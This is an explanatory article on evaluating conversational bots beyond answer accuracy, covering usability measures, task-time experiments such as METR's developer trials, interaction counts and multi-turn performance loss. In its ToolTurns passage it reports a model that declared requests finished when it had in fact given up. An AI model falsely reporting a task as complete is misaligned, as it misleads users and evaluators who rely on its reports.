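# How to evaluate conversational bots beyond answer accuracy

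## What conversational bots do and why correct answers are not enough

A conversational bot is software that people use by exchanging written or spoken messages with it, such as a coding assistant, customer service chatbot or voice assistant. The first well-known one was ELIZA, a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by picking out keywords and repeating the user's own phrases. Many newer bots run on large language models and generate a new reply to each message. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) found that authors use "chatbot", "dialogue system", "virtual assistant" and several other labels more or less interchangeably.

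The obvious way to evaluate a conversational bot is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure the user's experience. A customer may have to phrase a question six ways to get the correct refund policy. A developer may get a correct list that is too long to read. After reviewing 122 studies, Braggaar and colleagues concluded that evaluators in customer service should ask how different users experience the bot as well as whether they reach their goal. One reason is commercial. They cite research showing that customers blame the company more than the chatbot when a conversation ends badly.

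### Reactive and proactive bots

A reactive bot acts only when the user asks. A proactive bot starts exchanges or offers help that the user has not requested. Lebeuf (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Software Bots*, treats the two as ends of a range because the same bot can behave differently in different contexts. Lebeuf gives the example of a bot that reminds people they have not been to the gym for a few days.

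Not everyone would call that reminder proactive. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, object to applying the word to simple reminders and recommendations, because in its fuller sense it means anticipating a future state and acting to change it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) likewise reserves the term for software that observes what users do and infers their goals. The narrower sense is probably better for designers, but the wider one is more practical for measurement, where what matters is who started the exchange. An unrequested message takes the user's attention whether a timer or an inference triggered it, and it is worth sending only if the user is likely enough to want it.

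The meaning of a conversation count also depends on whether the bot or the user starts the conversations. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025) studied PITCH, a coaching bot that messaged 12 graduate students every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. Over 14 days this produced 336 conversations, exactly two per student per day, so the total reflects the schedule and doesn't measure how much the students wanted to talk to PITCH. The same total from a reactive bot, which waits for users to write first, would be evidence of demand.

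Answer quality alone is especially inadequate for judging proactive bots. Workshop participants proposed also judging them on their timing, whether they should have taken the initiative at all, and the mental burden they place on users, according to *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026).

### Three parts of usability

The usual vocabulary for what accuracy leaves out comes from ISO 9241-11, the part on usability in ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018). ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and ISO confirmed the text as current in 2023. The standard defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a particular context of use. Each of the three parts has its own definition:

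- Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals".
- Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved". Time, human effort, money and materials all count as resources.
- Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the thing meet that user's needs and expectations.

The wording affects how to test a bot. Effectiveness concerns the goals that users achieve, so a correct reply that the user misreads does not count towards it. Efficiency relates resources to results, so a bot that gives a wrong answer in two seconds is not efficient. ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so a bot's usability score applies only to the users, tasks and setting in the test.

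ISO's three-part scheme suits bots fairly well. Radziwill and Benton (2017), in *Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents*, collected quality attributes from several dozen papers and trade articles, sorted them two or three times, and noticed that they lined up with ISO's three parts.

A chatbot can also do better on one of the three parts and worse on another. In *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling*, Ren, Castro and colleagues (2024) asked 44 teams of three students to draw class diagrams, which are charts of a program's components. Each team drew one diagram by messaging a chatbot called SOCIO and another in Creately, a web-based drawing tool. The teams were faster and more satisfied with the chatbot, but the diagrams they made with it were slightly less complete when compared with an ideal version, so whether SOCIO is the better tool depends on how much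 a missing element matters.

### The MSRBot study

A small experiment shows how such an evaluation works and how much good results can leave out. In *MSRBot*, Abdellatif, Badran and Shihab (2019) built a reactive bot that answers questions about software repositories, the archives that hold a project's code, every recorded change to it (a "commit") and its bug reports. These archives contain the answers to everyday questions, such as who last modified a file, but finding them usually takes commands or scripts.

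MSRBot predates the current generation of language models and worked in fixed steps. For the question "Who modified Utilities.java?", one component picked out the file name and another classified the question's purpose, in this case finding out who had changed a file. The bot then filled the file name into a stored database query for that purpose, ran it, and put the result into a reply. It supported 15 kinds of question, which the researchers chose from earlier studies of what developers and managers ask. If it could not classify a question, it apologised and asked for a different one.

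Twelve graduate students took part, most with more than three years of professional development experience. Six worked on the Hibernate repository and six on the Kafka repository, both large open-source projects. Each did ten tasks twice, once with the bot and once by any other means, including web searches, scripts and specialised tools. They had up to 30 minutes per task. Two of the researchers then checked the bot's answers against results they had obtained themselves from the repositories.

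Participants got 109 of 120 tasks (90.8%) right with the bot, compared with 25.2% without it. The median time per task was 40 seconds with the bot. Without it, the median was 240 seconds for finished tasks and 600 seconds for all tasks. Participants asked the bot an average of 1.3 relevant questions per task and rated 90.0% of its answers useful or very useful. In interviews afterwards, some praised the bot for saving them from having to learn query commands.

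### Gaps in the MSRBot figures

The 90.0% covers only tasks that participants completed correctly. If every failed task had received a poor rating, the share would drop to roughly 82%. The 90.0% is also a share of answers. Abdellatif and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of participants, which is impossible because 90.0% of 12 people is not a whole number.

The remaining 10% of answers were correct, yet participants rated them only "fair". Some were long, terse listings of a year's commits, hard to sift through. Others left out the commit's identifying code because the researchers had assumed users would prefer a summary. A test of accuracy alone would not have revealed these problems.

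The times have a different weakness because they were measured in two ways. An online survey tool timed participants using the bot, from when they received a task to when they submitted it. In the manual round, participants timed themselves. The medians and maximums from that round are all whole minutes (4, 10, 29 and 30), which suggests rounding, while the bot's longest time was 1,666 seconds. Rounding cannot explain a gap of 200 seconds, but it would matter a good deal when comparing two bots that differ by ten seconds.

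The 240-second median leaves out the tasks people failed to answer, which were presumably the hardest, so it makes the manual method look faster. The 600-second figure includes those tasks and counts each as a full 30 minutes. Neither figure measures the time taken to reach a correct answer. Participants answered 62.6% of the manual tasks and got 25.2% of all manual tasks right, so only about two in five of the answers behind the 240-second median were correct.

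The design also favoured the bot. All ten tasks came from the 15 kinds of question it supported, so the 90.8% measures how well it handled requests within its range. Participants did the same ten tasks in both rounds, so what they learned in the first could help them in the second. Ren and colleagues reduced that problem by giving each team a different task for each tool and varying which tool came first.

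None of this overturns the main result, because the gap in correct tasks is too wide. The study also compares the bot with ordinary methods, which many bot evaluations don't attempt. But it cannot support a precise estimate of time saved or any claim about questions outside the bot's range.

### Further measures and where they belong

Abdellatif and colleagues listed measures that evaluators might use besides usefulness, speed and accuracy. These include how often a person uses the bot in a period such as a week and how many interactions they need to finish a task. The researchers also suggested tracking the user's sentiment through the conversation, and judging how smoothly the conversation flows, how easily the bot adapts to new contexts and how well it can explain its behaviour.

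They were unsure how to interpret interaction counts. The count could measure speed, because more questions take more time, but total time may already cover that. It could equally measure satisfaction, if users dislike long exchanges. They also remarked that the count may not be a valid measure of speed for a proactive bot, because the bot always starts the conversation.

The researchers' own average of 1.3 questions per task is ambiguous. Participants asked 156 relevant questions for 120 tasks, or 36 more than the minimum. The researchers found only 11 cases in which someone had to reword a question after the bot failed. Such rewordings are repairs, meaning turns used to correct or rephrase something misunderstood (a turn is one message by the user or the bot). Some of the other extra questions were presumably follow-ups by people who wanted to know more, and the average doesn't separate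 these from questions asked out of frustration.

The table below places each measure under the part of usability that it mainly serves, with the corresponding MSRBot result.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | Part of usability | MSRBot result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the user met the goal, judged against a known right outcome | Effectiveness | 90.8% with the bot, 25.2% without |
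| Task completion time | Time from receiving a task to finishing it, with checking and correction | Efficiency | Median 40 seconds with the bot, 240 or 600 without |
| Interaction count | Turns, questions or sessions per task or per week | Efficiency | 1.3 questions per task |
| Conversational smoothness | Delays, misunderstandings, repetition and irrelevant replies | Efficiency | 11 rewordings after a failure |
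| User satisfaction | The user's own judgement, usually a rating | Satisfaction | 90.0% of answers useful or very useful, correct tasks only |
| Sentiment tracking | Whether the user's words suggest a positive or negative feeling, turn by turn | Satisfaction | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ren and colleagues also put message counts under efficiency, and smoothness belongs there for a similar reason, since every delay or repair takes the user's time and effort. But smoothness also bears on satisfaction, because people notice a halting conversation and may rate the bot lower for it. Sessions per week are an awkward interaction count because they reflect willingness to come back more than effort. In the experiments that Ren and colleagues reviewed, wanting to use a chatbot again was classed under satisfaction.

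### Correlation and criterion validity

The usual way to test whether a measure belongs in such a table is correlation, which describes how far two quantities move together. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rise together in perfect proportion, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 there is no consistent pattern of that kind. *Statistics decrypted*, a guide to statistical practice, distinguishes Pearson's version, which suits straight-line relations in normally distributed data, from Spearman's, which compares ranks and so suits data such as five-point ratings.

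Suppose an evaluator has the number of repairs and the user's rating for each of 200 conversations, and the correlation between the two is r = −0.6. Conversations with more repairs then tend to get lower ratings, but this does not prove that repairs cause the low ratings, since difficult tasks could produce both.

Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts the outside outcome it is meant to stand for. A company might use the rating at the end of a support chat as a sign that it has solved the customer's problem. The criterion would be whether the customer gets in touch about the same problem again within, say, a week. If customers who gave five stars get in touch again as often as those who gave two, the rating has little criterion validity for that purpose, however carefully the company collects it. When the outcome comes later, as here, the term is predictive validity. For AI systems,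 *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

Abdellatif and colleagues made this kind of claim when they wrote that a large number of interactions lowers users' satisfaction. They cited a company's web page, a Forrester market report and a magazine article on software bots as support. They could have made a first check using their own logs and usefulness ratings, though only a rough one, because they had 12 participants.

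## Measuring task completion time

Timestamps in chat logs are easy to collect, but they measure only the time people spend with the bot. They leave out any work people do after closing the chat, and they don't show how long the same task would have taken without the bot. An evaluator needs an experiment to find out whether a bot saves time.

### Setting up the comparison

Tasks should come from what users ask for, such as a random sample of last month's support requests. The MSRBot study instead drew its tasks from the list of things the bot can do.

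The evaluator should also settle the tasks before deciding who gets the bot. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features they meant to work on, and a simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Earlier researchers had counted lines of code or submissions, which can rise simply because people with AI write wordier code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

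The baseline should be the time users take with their normal method, including all the resources they usually use. For a customer service chatbot, these might be the help pages, a search engine and a phone call. Excluding some of them from the baseline can make the bot look faster by comparison.

Random assignment matters because people use a bot when they expect it to help, so the bot tasks in everyday logs are the ones that suit it. Each task should stay in its assigned group even if the user ignores the bot. Becker and colleagues did not require developers to use the AI tools, and developers went without them in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings. Their result therefore measures the effect of having access to the tools, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to buy them.

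Evaluators should start and stop timing at the same points for every participant. Timing could start when participants open the task description and stop when they submit an answer they are satisfied with. In software, the work often continues after submission because a colleague reviews the code and asks for changes. Becker and colleagues counted that time too, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Evaluators should also decide beforehand how to handle interruptions, since one MSRBot participant forgot about a task and exceeded the time limit.

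A time limit keeps sessions affordable. It should be long enough for most people to finish using their normal method, and a small pilot will show how long that is.

### One condition per person or both

Some people work twice as fast as others. If each person does some tasks with the bot and some without, much of that difference cancels out and the experiment needs fewer participants. But people learn as they go, so nobody should do the same task twice, and the evaluator should vary which condition comes first.

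*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) followed this plan with 44 professional developers and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each developer wrote two pieces of Java code, one with Copilot and one without any AI. Both tasks relied on security programming interfaces, which are ready-made components for jobs such as encrypting a connection. Four groups of 11 covered every combination of task order and Copilot use. Six other people had piloted the tasks to check that they fitted the time available.

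All 44 developers produced working code on the simpler task, opening a secure connection to a server, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code, and the average time was 23 minutes. Without it, 10 of 22 did, and the average was 62 minutes.

These times measure how long developers took to write working code. Mousavi and colleagues had told them that security would count, but none of the code was fully secure in either condition, so it is unknown how long a secure version would have taken with or without Copilot. Developers had two hours for both tasks together, so anyone who struggled with the first had less time for the second. Nobody did the same task in both conditions, so the comparison on each task is between two different groups of 22 people. Differences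 in personal speed cancel only if the analyst combines the two tasks.

Testing each person in only one condition is better when the first condition would spoil the results of the second. *Talk2X* (Krupp, Hevesi and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that answers questions about the website of a European platform for sharing AI research. Everyone got the same six questions, including who runs the platform and where to find a particular dataset about mushrooms. Someone who had already found the dataset with the chatbot couldn't search the website for it afresh, so the study randomly assigned 57 people to the chatbot and 51 to the website alone.

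The chatbot group took 790 seconds on average, 36% less than the website group's 1,233. On the five questions that had a right answer, the chatbot group answered 88% correctly and the website group 69%, so the chatbot group did not sacrifice accuracy for speed. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individual times spread around the average, were 411 and 544 seconds, roughly half of each average. With that much variation between people, a comparison of separate groups needs many participants.

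The weak point is the baseline, because the website group could not use a search engine, which is how many people normally find a page. Nearly everyone was also new to the platform, while a regular visitor would already know where things are. The 443-second saving is therefore good evidence for newcomers who have to stay on the site, but weaker evidence for anyone else.

### Why averages mislead

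Task times are usually skewed because they can't go below zero, but a few people take very long and pull the mean up. If nine people take one minute and one person takes 31, the mean is four minutes, while the median (the middle value) is one minute, which is how long most people took.

For this reason many evaluators report medians. However, Sauro and Lewis ran simulations with data from 61 usability tasks, each with a large sample of users, and found that the median of a sample is a biased estimate of the median of all users. The geometric mean had on average 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. It is the average of the logarithms of the times, converted back into seconds, so long times affect it much less than they affect an ordinary average.

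Logarithms also turn a difference into a ratio, which is usually what people want to know ("a fifth faster"). Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to their tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. Developers made this forecast before random assignment, and it serves as a proxy for difficulty. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Interpreting this as a change in average time requires assuming that log times have the same spread in both conditions.

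The ordinary mean is still useful to a manager who wants to know how many staff hours a bot will save, because that depends on the total time, including the slow cases.

### Unfinished tasks

Suppose that without the bot, three of five tasks take 120, 180 and 240 seconds, and the evaluator stops the other two at the 1,800-second limit. With the bot, five tasks take 60, 90, 200, 220 and 600 seconds. Which condition is faster depends on how the evaluator counts the two unfinished tasks.

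| Summary | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Median of finished tasks | 180 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Median of all tasks | 240 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Mean of all tasks, unfinished ones counted as 1,800 | 828 seconds | 234 seconds |

The median time for finished tasks is lower without the bot, but it covers only the three quickest tasks in that condition, compared with all five with the bot. The 600-second task may be one that nobody could finish without the bot, in which case the comparison penalises the bot for making it possible.

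The median of all tasks avoids this, because the middle value is 240 seconds whether the two stopped tasks would have needed 1,900 seconds or 19,000. The mean depends on the time limit. If the evaluator had allowed an hour and the same two tasks were still unfinished, the mean without the bot would have been 1,548 seconds instead of 828. The geometric mean also depends on the limit, but less. The median fails once more than half the tasks run out of time, because it then equals the limit. The evaluator can then use survival analysis, a family of methods from medical research that treats a stopped task as having taken "at least 1,800 seconds".

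It is safer to report the success rate first and use the median time across all tasks, including failed ones, as the main time. *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds*, a comparison of 15 professional teams measuring usability, instead recommends leaving failed tasks out of the average time and reporting the success rate beside it. That is reasonable for means, which depend heavily on the time limit when failed tasks are included, but people tend to quote the time and forget the success rate. If the time for finished tasks alone is included at all, it should be clearly labelled.

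### Slower but more often right

A task that ends in a wrong answer is in a sense unfinished, though the log records it as finished. Schmidhuber, Schlögl and Ploder (2021) illustrate this problem in *Cognitive Load and Productivity Implications in Human-Chatbot Interaction*. They randomly split 22 people into two groups of 11 and gave them 13 small tasks in business software that none of them had used before. One group could use a chatbot that matched each message to a known type of request and searched the software's data or returned a prepared answer. The other group used the software alone.

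The chatbot group took longer than the comparison group, averaging 33 minutes against 29, but 86.2% of its answers were correct, against 63.8%. It therefore gave about 19% more correct answers per minute.

Schmidhuber and colleagues put the advantage at 60%. Their formula divides correct answers by both time and the participants' ratings of how demanding the work felt, and the chatbot group gave lower ratings. More than half of the 60% therefore comes from those ratings, which are worth reporting separately. The four-minute gap is also uncertain, since individual times ranged from 22 to 45 minutes with the chatbot and from 17 to 50 without. The study predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence about current bots, but the same conflict between speed and correctness can arise with any of them.

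### Active work, waiting and checking

Users can spend their time very differently with two bots that have the same completion time. A user might spend five minutes typing with one bot, but one minute typing, two waiting and two checking the answer with the other. The two bots need different improvements, so it helps to record typing, waiting and checking time separately.

Timestamps in a chat log roughly divide task completion time into two parts. The time between the user's message and the bot's reply is waiting. The time between the reply and the user's next message covers reading, checking, typing and taking breaks, which the log doesn't record separately.

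Screen recordings can show how people spend their time on a task, but analysing them takes a lot of work. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, with categories such as writing code, prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They had to discard many recordings, for instance because the video was broken or its length did not match the time the developer had reported. In the usable recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Faster responses could have saved them little time, whereas better suggestions might have saved a good deal.

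A change to the bot can move time from one part of a task to another. In *Who Thinks First*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short argumentative essay and then, without AI help, check eight AI-written passages for errors. Some wrote with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one that would not draft text until they had stated their own position and a supporting argument. The second group spent longer on the essay and less time checking the passages, and total time did not differ significantly. An evaluator who timed only the essay would have concluded that the restriction slowed people down. The researchers supplied the passages, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people check their own AI-assisted work faster.

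### Clocked time and believed time

Asking people how much time a bot saved them costs far less than running an experiment, but METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to treat their answers with caution. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The AI tools were from February to June 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

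Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Among outsiders, economists forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers forecast 38%.

The raw averages showed an even larger slowdown, 34%. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, where the forecast time without AI averaged 116 minutes, compared with 106 in the other group. The forecast term in the equation corrects for this difference.

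The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without, but they misjudged the difference the AI made. The trial's task times came from the developers' own records, written down after each task. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, against 24% from the written records of the same tasks. People can apparently log a task's time well enough just after finishing it, but an overall impression at the end of several months is much less reliable.

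Developers might have abandoned hard tasks when AI was forbidden, which could have distorted the result. They failed to complete seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks that they had committed to. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was still 21%. The finding is therefore fairly solid for these people, projects and tools, but Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to unfamiliar code or later models.

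### What METR's follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI access now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. The estimates no longer showed a slowdown, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

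METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the experiment began to lose the people and tasks that gain most from AI. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

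*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall time saving of 6%, and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since such tasks were the most likely to be missing from the data.

The follow-up showed that the 2025 slowdown is not a good guide to newer tools, but it did not supply a dependable number to replace it. It also exposed a limit of letting people choose their own tasks. This makes an experiment realistic, but once people depend on a bot, they will not submit tasks they might have to do without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. Another option is to allow each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which removes the reason to hold back particular tasks. But this would put off even more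 of the developers who dislike working without AI, and it needs more participants to detect the same effect.

### When the bot works while the user does something else

Another problem in the second trial was that some developers could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent, a bot that carries out long tasks by itself, was running. Evaluators of any agent will face this problem.

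Suppose a developer gives one agent a task at 9:02 and another agent a second task at 9:06, answers a question from one of them at 9:34, and accepts both results at 9:55. The elapsed time is 53 minutes for the first task and 49 for the second. These add up to 102 minutes, although only 53 minutes passed, and the developer may have worked for 15 of them.

Elapsed time is the right measure when someone is waiting for the result, such as a customer expecting a refund, while active human time is the right measure for labour costs. Evaluators should report both when they can, without adding up elapsed times that overlap.

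Active time is hard to observe directly. METR (2026) estimated it from 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many agents were running. The developer above typed in three windows, so the estimate would be 30 minutes. The method counts ten minutes for a single "yes" and nothing for half an hour spent reading code without typing.

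METR had a large language model read transcripts and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. Dividing this estimate by active time gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Based on only 34 comparisons, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, and usually higher. METR also asked several staff members to estimate their own savings factors, and all gave lower figures than this method did.

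METR treats even an accurate time savings factor as an upper limit on the overall gain. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day. The gain shrinks further if some of the work was not worth doing by hand. In one sample of eight code submissions, about half the work was work the staff member would not have done without AI.

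Survey wording can also separate speed from value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median answer was three times as fast for speed and 1.4 to 2 times as much for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

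## Counting interactions

Interaction counts are easy to collect because every chat log already contains them. Choosing what to count and interpreting the number for a particular bot are harder.

### Counting rules

Evaluators define a "turn" in different ways. If each message is a turn, a question and its reply count as two. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of customer service chats at Nubank, a Brazilian online bank, by counting only the customers' messages. For coding agents, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* counts everything between two human inputs as one turn, however many steps the agent takes. Published turn counts are comparable only if they use the same definition.

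The rules below suit most bots that people message with a goal in mind.

| Count | Counting rule |
|---|---|
| User turns | Every message the user sends, including a button press that replaces a message |
| Bot turns | Every message the user can see. Leave out internal steps such as searches, and list unrequested messages separately |
| Turns per task | All user and bot turns about one task, even if the user returns to it in a later session |
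| Repairs | Turns by either side that correct or rephrase something misunderstood |
| Rephrased questions | User turns that repeat a request in other words because the bot misunderstood it. These are also repairs |
| Hand-offs to a person | Conversations that pass from the bot to staff. List refused requests for a person separately |
| Abandoned conversations | Conversations that the user leaves with the goal unmet and no hand-off |
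| Sessions per week | Periods of use with at least 30 minutes of silence between them, divided by everyone who has tried the bot |

Suppose a customer asks where a refund is, and the bot replies with the refund policy. The customer rephrases the question, the bot asks for the order number, the customer sends it, and the bot gives the payment date. That makes three user turns and three bot turns. The customer's second message counts as both a repair and a rephrased question. The third message, with the order number, is neither, because the bot had understood the request and needed only that number to answer it.

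Rephrased questions are difficult to find automatically because they may share no words with the previous question, while a follow-up can share most of them. It is safer to have two people label a sample of user turns separately and see how often they agree.

A conversation without a hand-off is not necessarily a success, because the customer may have given up. Nubank's self-service rate avoids this problem by counting only sessions in which customers completed their case without asking for a person. Some hand-offs are also the right outcome, because some requests need a member of staff. When Alcobaça and colleagues tested new versions of one Nubank bot, they had an LLM judge (a large language model that scores conversations) decide whether each hand-off had been unnecessary.

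Abandonment is the hardest thing to count from a log, because someone who got the answer and left looks the same as someone who gave up. At Nubank, 24.3% of customers' conversations contained a single customer message. Some of those customers presumably got what they needed from the first reply, but it is impossible to tell how many from the log alone. To help distinguish the two groups, an evaluator can check for a phone call or a second chat about the same problem in the following days.

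Average weekly sessions per user can rise while total use falls if the average leaves out people who quit. Suppose 100 people use a bot twice a week, then half of them quit and the others start using it three times a week. Sessions per remaining user rise from two to three, while total sessions fall from 200 to 150. Dividing by all 100 people gives 1.5 sessions per person, down from two.

### How one number can mean opposite things

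A long conversation can mean that the bot kept misunderstanding the user, or that the user was exploring or enjoying the conversation. A short one can mean that the first answer was enough or that the user gave up, so MSRBot's average of 1.3 questions per task is ambiguous.

What a turn count probably means depends on what people use the bot for. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) classified conversational systems by the number of turns a session should have. A web search should return the answer immediately, while a customer service or travel planning bot needs several turns to collect details. A social chatbot, which people talk to for company, should reach ten or more turns.

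XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014, is a well-known example of a bot designed for long conversations. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) measures the bot's success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between bot and user in a session. The developers knew that this measure could mislead, because bland replies that ask users what they mean can lengthen a conversation, and useful skills can shorten it by finishing tasks sooner. They therefore averaged it over millions of active users for one to six months, which they believed would remove many ways of inflating the figure.

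*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) treats turns per session as a sign of short-term engagement and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. It reports that XiaoIce eventually averaged 23 turns per session. Neither measure shows whether the conversations helped people.

Some bots, such as those that recommend products, films or music through dialogue, fall between these two types. Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on them in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems*. Most researchers who counted interaction steps treated fewer as better, but in one music application, longer sessions were associated with more songs played. Jannach and colleagues also point out that people who look at many items may be finding plenty of interesting options, or may be failing to find the one they want.

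The evaluator can often tell these cases apart by sorting the user turns into new requests, answers to the bot's questions, and repairs. A conversation with ten user turns suggests exploration if all of them are new requests, but trouble if six are repairs. Sorting does not help with very short conversations, where the evaluator needs to know the outcome.

### Turns per success

Even when shorter conversations are clearly better, average length can favour the wrong bot. This can happen, for example, when an evaluator compares two customer service bots on the same kinds of request.

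| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that succeed | 50% | 90% |
| Average user turns in successes | 4 | 7 |
| Average user turns in failures | 8 | 10 |
| Average user turns in all conversations | 6 | 7.3 |
| User turns per success | 12 | 8.1 |

Bot A looks better both on successful conversations alone and on all conversations. But its successes may be quick only because it succeeds with the easy requests. The same effect distorts the median time of finished tasks.

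Turns per success corrects for this by dividing all user turns, including those in failed conversations, by the number of successes:

turns per success = average turns per conversation ÷ success rate

Over 100 conversations, users of bot A send 50 × 4 + 50 × 8 = 600 messages and get 50 successes, or 12 messages per success. Users of bot B send 90 × 7 + 10 × 10 = 730 messages and get 90 successes, or 8.1 messages per success.

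If everyone who failed kept trying with the same chance of success each time, users of bot A would need an average of 12 messages to succeed. In practice, a bot that fails on a request will probably fail on it again, so some users would need more messages and others would never succeed.

The measure can also favor a bot that fails quickly. A third bot might succeed as often and as quickly as A, but give up after one user turn when it can't help. It would need only 5 turns per success, fewer than B, even though it fails half its users. Reports should therefore always give the success rate alongside turns per success.

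*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine language models as agents that answer requests by calling online services. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls, 3.6 per conversation, and an LLM judge gave it the highest score for efficiency. But it met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate of the nine. In 6.9% of the cases where it declared a request finished, it had given up.

### When extra turns cause the failure

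Difficult tasks produce long conversations. With bots built on language models, though, spreading a request over several messages can itself make the answer worse.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 test instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long he will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and the numbers come in later messages. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

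Fifteen models did the tasks ten times under each of three conditions. On average, they scored 39% lower when the pieces arrived over several messages than when they received the original instruction in one message. With all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models could answer after every message, and on tasks with a right answer, one correct answer was enough. This should have helped them.

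Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and build on their own wrong answers. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the request into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

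Later tests found smaller losses. In a retest by Laban's team, described in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some newer models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models that looked up documents before answering. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Gemma 4 31B lost almost nothing.

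Handa and Azad also found a different cause of the loss, which was rewording the question into pieces. This lowered scores by about 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, averaged across their seven search methods, which is more than the total loss of 5.1. Spreading the pieces over several messages raised scores slightly, probably because each message triggered a new search. Without any document search, the pattern was closer to the original finding, and spreading the pieces out lowered scores by a further 1.5 points.

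The weakness may come from training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to a complete one, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reduced the performance loss without retraining the model by adding a component that turns vague messages into explicit instructions.

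The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, so an evaluator should measure it for the bot being tested by sending the same requests whole and in pieces. A test with only complete requests will overrate a bot whose users supply details gradually.

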